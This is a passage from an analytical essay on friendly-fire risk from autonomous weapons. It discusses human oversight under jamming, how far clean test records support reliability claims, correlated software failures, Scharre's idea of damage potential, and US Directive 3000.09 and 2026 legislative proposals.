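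When communications fail, nobody can give approval, so the robot follows the default its designers chose. If that default is to hold fire, an enemy can disarm the robot with a jammer, and if it is to fire freely, the enemy can use the same jammer to remove the check that protects friendly troops. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in the field. An operator at the front can't add a second radio link or get a better picture of the battlefield, so an army has to settle these conditions before it buys the robot.

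### Autonomous weapons in trained hands

Good crews could reduce many of these problems. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), David Deptula argues that experienced operators who know the law of war can use autonomous weapons to reduce harm. Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, commanded the force that patrolled the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, where Iraqi troops had put anti-aircraft weapons next to sites protected by the law of war. He had aircraft attack these weapons with inert bombs, which contain no explosive, and so destroyed targets that he couldn't lawfully have hit with ordinary bombs.

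Deptula expects autonomy to extend this sort of care. Target-recognition software doesn't get tired, hungry or frightened, and it can sort through far more data than a person can. Uncrewed aircraft can usually stay over an area longer than crewed ones, so they have more time to be sure of a target. Deptula also quotes a summary from the United Nations talks, which lists "reducing the need for immediate fires in self-defense" among the possible benefits of autonomous technology. A country that gave up these weapons while Russia and China kept them might lose a war and far more of its soldiers than it would have lost to friendly fire.

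This is a serious argument when applied to the robot at the tree line. A skilled crew would find out where the neighbouring patrols were, load the current codes, set an arc over closed ground and switch off automatic fire when a patrol was overdue. A robot operated by such a crew might well shoot fewer friendly soldiers than a frightened squad would, so forbidding it could lead to more friendly deaths.

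Deptula gives no error rates, however, and writes mostly about aircraft and civilians. Deptula also concludes too quickly that autonomous weapons are by definition not indiscriminate, on the grounds that they can select targets. A return-fire robot selects its targets, but on Kiska it would have selected only friends. Greater precision doesn't fix this, and Wilkins and colleagues point out that it increases the risk of fratricide in one respect, since a friend targeted by mistake is more likely to be hit.

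The case also depends on armies training the crews, and the Patriot record is not encouraging. Most armed ground robots would presumably go to infantry platoons, whose soldiers would have to learn the robots' weaknesses on top of their other duties.

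## What testing can show about reliability

Before sending an armed robot out with an infantry platoon, an army will want to know its reliability, meaning its rate of wrong engagements under stated conditions. The conditions have to be stated because the same return-fire robot did far worse in the earlier illustration of a town at night than in ordinary fighting.

The most useful measure of friendly fire is the number of mistakes per encounter with friendly troops. Testing for this matters when a robot has some way of checking who is shooting. A robot that returns fire without checking needs no such test, since it shoots back at every friend who shoots at it.

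### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that friendly troops fire towards such a robot in *n* independent trials, and it correctly holds fire every time. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this value the 95% upper bound on *p*. It is about 1% after 300 trials without a failure and about 0.1% after 3,000.

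The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A robot that completes 300 trials without a failure may have a failure rate of 0.9% or close to zero, and the trials can't distinguish between the two. One failure in *n* trials raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, which is 0.16% for 3,000 trials.

Only trials with friendly shooters count towards *n*. In an exercise with 1,000 bursts of fire, 2% of them from friends, the robot faces 20 friendly bursts. If it makes no mistakes, an engineer can truthfully report "1,000 engagements without an error", but the upper bound on its failure rate with friends is still about 14%. In the town, where 150 of every 1,000 bursts are friendly, that rate would mean about 21 attacks on its own side.

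Even a low failure rate adds up across a large force. If 1,000 robots each come under friendly fire ten times during a war, a failure rate of 0.1% means about ten attacks on friendly troops. Running 3,000 trials without a failure cannot rule out that rate.

### When combat differs from the test range

The 3/*n* bound applies to conditions like those of the trials. Suppose that a share *q* of the robot's encounters in combat are of a kind that the testers never staged. Its overall failure rate is then

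(1 − *q*) × *p*(tested) + *q* × *p*(untested).

Suppose 3,000 trials without an error put the robot's error rate in tested situations below 0.1%. If 5% of encounters in combat are unlike those tested, and the robot gets half of them wrong, its overall error rate is about 2.6%, or about 26 times the upper limit from the tests. Another 30,000 trials of the same kind would barely change this figure, because nearly all the errors come from the new encounters.

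The encounters that matter most for friendly fire are likely to be the untested ones, because it is hard to stage a patrol getting lost. Soldiers in an exercise usually know that the robot is there and that nobody will die. A tester who scripts a patrol to get lost at 0200 has also already decided what sort of confusion the robot will meet.

Safety rules make tests of these weapons less realistic. Testers can't have soldiers fire live rounds at a robot while other soldiers stand beside it. Blanks produce a muzzle blast but no shock wave, so they leave out one of the two sounds the robot uses to detect gunfire. Testers could mount rifles on remote-controlled stands and fire real bullets at an unattended robot thousands of times. This would test the sensors well, but it would omit things soldiers do in combat, such as shouting, throwing smoke and following a platoon leader's mistaken order.

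Mock battles with real units are closer to real combat, but they produce few usable trials. If each battle produced two bursts of friendly fire towards a robot, an army would need 150 battles to collect 300 trials. Simulation can supply millions of trials, but simulated patrols get lost only in ways that programmers have anticipated.

### Damage before anyone can stop it

Even a good estimate of the failure rate doesn't measure how much harm each failure does. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) makes that harm central to the case for caution. Scharre assumes that an autonomous weapon works properly under most conditions and considers what happens when it doesn't. Scharre's answer depends on *damage potential*, the harm a malfunctioning weapon could do before a person can correct it.

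The damage an autonomous weapon could do depends on what it fires and at whom, its rate of fire, its ammunition supply, its range, and how long a person takes to intervene. A soldier who must approve each engagement can refuse the next one after the first goes wrong. In the worst case, an autonomous weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

Take a robot whose machine gun fires ten rounds a second, and suppose that a supervisor needs five seconds to see the mistake and press the stop button. Each mistake then sends 50 bullets at friendly troops. With a failure rate of 0.2%, that averages 0.1 bullets per friendly encounter. A clumsier robot that fails 1% of the time, but must stop for approval after five rounds, averages 0.05. By this measure the robot that makes five times as many mistakes does half the damage. (The real advantage is smaller, because the first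 few rounds catch people before they have taken cover.)

An engineer can make a weapon safer without improving how it selects targets, by limiting its ammunition, its arc of fire or the length of its bursts. These limits are also easier to test than target selection, because a few afternoons on a range are enough to show whether a gun stops after five rounds.

The operator often learns of a failure only after it has happened, so Scharre doesn't claim that a person prevents the first mistake. A supervisor of a fast machine may have what Scharre calls "merely the illusion of control", like a passenger told to grab the wheel of a self-driving car in heavy motorway traffic. The Patriot crews of 2003 had a similar problem.

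### The same mistake in every copy

Scharre's other main concern is correlated failure, in which many copies of a weapon fail together, so an army has to consider the damage they could do in total. Scharre warns of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack friendly forces because of hacking, enemy deception, a software error or an unexpected situation.

Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computer systems all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Everyone knew that the date line existed, but nobody had discovered in testing what crossing it would do to the software. A ninth F-22 would not have worked as a backup, because it would have had the same fault.

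Correlated failures also make a test record look better than it is. In a force of 100 robots, say each comes under friendly fire once a night and has a 1% chance of responding by attacking its own side. If their failures are independent, about one robot attacks each night, and the chance of ten or more doing so on the same night is below one in a million. If they instead share a fault that a rare condition triggers on one night in 100, all 100 attack on that night and none attack on the other 99, when tests would find no failures. The average is the same, but an army can survive one attack a night far more easily than 100 at once.

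Suppose the army tests the robots for 30 nights. With the shared fault, there is a 74% chance that nothing goes wrong. The testers could then report 3,000 clean encounters and a ceiling of 0.1%, when the real rate is 1%. Because encounters on the same night weren't independent, the testers had only 30 trials for this kind of fault, one per night, and the ceiling should have been about 10%.

People differ more than copies of a program do. In Diyala, the Apache crews held fire while the soldiers in the marketplace were shooting. But human mistakes can also spread through a unit. When Pat Tillman's squad leader shot at the ridge, the other men on the vehicle fired too, and on Kiska each patrol's gunfire seemed to confirm the next patrol's fears. Shared training can also produce the same mistake in units that never meet, as with the Patriot crews who had all learned to trust the system.

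The difference is one of degree, but it is large. A human mistake usually spreads by sight, sound or radio, and someone along the way may refuse to pass it on, as the driver who recognised Tillman's group did, though the firing continued. A software fault is already present in every copy of the software. An army could make failures less correlated by buying robots with separately written software, at a higher cost, but they would still fail together if they relied on the same satellite signal and it was jammed.

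### Rules, learned systems and unfamiliar conditions

Scharre has since argued that both rule-based and learned systems fail badly outside the conditions they were built for. The reasons are already in the 2016 paper: a rule-based system does exactly what its programmers wrote, even when that no longer makes sense, and a learned system can respond to unfamiliar input in ways that nobody would guess. In a 2015 experiment that Scharre cites, neural networks identified animals or other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence, in pictures that looked to people like static or wavy lines.

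Failures of simple rules are easier to foresee than failures of learned systems. Anyone who reads a return-fire rule can work out what it would do on Kiska without running a trial, but no one can read a trained network this way, so its developers depend much more heavily on tests. Learned systems have become far better at handling unfamiliar situations since 2016. They now fail in a narrower range of conditions, but a commander still has to know which ones.

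Ordinary programming errors also reduce reliability. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even at the lower rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. NASA eliminated the errors in the space shuttle's code, but that code had only about 500,000 lines, and the work took teams of engineers enormous effort. These figures are old, and better tools for checking code should lower the error rates.

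### Correcting an error everywhere at once

The best counterargument also relies on the robots being identical copies. If one robot shoots at a friendly patrol because it mistook an echo for a muzzle blast, engineers can find the fault, correct it and send the new software to every robot in the army, perhaps within days. An army can't correct its soldiers this way. Patriot crews were still making mistakes like those of 2003 in tests years later, although the Army had changed their training to prevent them.

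Over a long war, this advantage could outweigh the danger of correlated failure. But someone has to notice the mistake, which is far from certain when a drone destroys itself along with the evidence, and the mistake has to be one that software can fix. If the robot fired because it had no information about a neighbouring patrol, new code won't supply that information. Robots cut off by jamming would also keep running the old version.

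Correcting a robot's program also weakens the test record. Suppose that a robot fails in trial 2,000, its engineers change the program, and the next 1,000 trials have no failures. The cautious value of *n* for the new version is 1,000. The earlier trials are still some evidence if the change was small, but small changes sometimes have large effects. An army that updates its robots every week may never collect 3,000 trials of any one version.

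Robots can make up for some of what staged tests miss by keeping records. A soldier who nearly shoots a friend and then recognises him seldom reports it, whereas a robot can log every burst of fire it detects and what it decides to do. An army could even have a robot make decisions in real combat with no control over the gun, then compare those decisions with what the soldiers did and who turned out to be shooting. This would test the robot in conditions that testers can't stage. Somebody would still have to establish who fired each burst, which is hardest in the confused fights that matter most.

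### What US policy requires

The 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must break off or ask the operator for further input. Before the weapon is fielded, testers must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Later software changes require further testing, and the service that owns the weapon must monitor the operating environment for changes that also require it.

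Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. A substantial change in the algorithms, the targets or the intended environment requires a new review. A robot approved for open farmland may therefore need another approval before it fights in a town, which is consistent with the idea that reliability depends on both the weapon and the conditions of its use.

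The robot at the tree line would need this review because it is autonomous and shoots at people. Several other kinds of weapon would not:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles by attacking equipment, such as incoming missiles, in sudden or massed attacks
- similar supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles
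- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

Patriot would probably fall under the exemption for defending bases, despite its record. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

Under the directive, developers are to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", but it sets no numerical limit on failures. It specifies that this doesn't mean a weapon that never fires, which is sensible, since such a weapon would never hit friendly troops but would be useless. An under secretary is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Without a published figure, nobody outside the Department can tell whether a weapon needed 300 clean trials or 30,000. The Department also told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the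 review of any particular weapon.

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 rewrite of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusts the military to put reliability first. The military has strong reasons not to buy weapons that shoot its own soldiers. It had the same reasons with the Patriot missile system, yet Patriot's developers never fully fixed the misclassifications that tests had revealed.

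The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on six of the ten had identified risks in using their projects operationally, but officials on three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the projects after deployment. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons.

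There is also pressure to approve systems quickly. Under a September 2026 memorandum on counter-drone equipment, commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* (2026). The memorandum allows interim approvals where testing points to low or manageable risk, and services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. After Tower 22, it is hard to object to counting delay as a risk. But the rule on repeat reviews is weak because somebody has to recognize when a use has materially changed. A turret that is safe above an empty desert perimeter may not be safe above a trench with friendly troops behind the target.

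### Revising the rules in 2026

As of December 5, 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the update of the directive that was due in early September, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without publishing the new text. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it.

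That doctrine envisions moving from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In Scharre's terms, this increases damage potential even if the error rate stays the same, because the monitor can react only after the machine has begun to act. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

Congress may put some of the testing requirements into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a text that largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The text would make the senior review a legal requirement. It would also require that operators can supervise and stop a weapon and that there are records of how it selected its targets.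 Failures, unintended behaviour and near misses would go into a new repository.

The repository could be the most useful part for preventing friendly fire, because near misses are so poorly recorded now. But the Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that the weapons work in realistic conditions, and this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Realistic trials that include lost patrols are slow and expensive, so they would be an obvious cut.

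None of this was law by mid-November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House had passed its defence bill, the full Senate had not taken up its committee's version, and staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't finish by January 3, 2027, both bills expire. Liang describes the House committee's version as less specific and more deferential to the Pentagon.

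Other proposals, made in January 2026, would certify the people who use the weapons. The directive already requires the services to certify that operators have been trained, so the value of a new certificate would depend on what people had to do to earn it. A test in which some of the incoming fire came from friendly forces, without warning, would be worth much more than a course of scripted drills, which would repeat the mistake the Army made with Patriot.

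The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them, a gap addressed by an April 2026 call for a legal minimum of human involvement. Just Security notes that in 2016 the United States called this vagueness deliberate because the right level varies with the situation. Flexibility makes sense for a warship facing a swarm of missiles. For a robot beside infantry, a minimum that required a person to approve each new target would stop it from automatically firing back at the lost patrol, although a frightened soldier could still approve the same shot.

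### Friendly soldiers and the rule of distinction

The rule of *distinction* in the law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to direct attacks only at combatants and other military objectives. The rule protects civilians, and a force's own soldiers are combatants, so killing them in an honest mistake doesn't normally breach it. Their protection comes mostly from their own army's orders, safety rules and discipline. After Tarnak Farm, for example, the Air Force punished Harry Schmidt for dereliction of duty, not for a war crime.

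A weapon could therefore do well in a test of distinction and still be dangerous to its own side. Software that separates armed soldiers from civilians would correctly label the lost patrol as soldiers. On ground with no civilians, a return-fire robot might pass a legal review under the law of war and still be a serious threat to every friendly patrol. The directive's testing requirements are broader because they cover all unintended engagements, including those against friendly soldiers.

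Friendly fire and mistaken attacks on civilians often overlap. The police auxiliaries in Diyala wore civilian clothes and carried rifles, and a householder shooting at burglars produces the same muzzle flash as an insurgent. A robot that fires at the flash could kill either. Testers could study both dangers by staging armed civilians and lost soldiers in the same trials, but they would have to count the results separately, because a low error rate with one group is weak evidence of a low error rate with the other.
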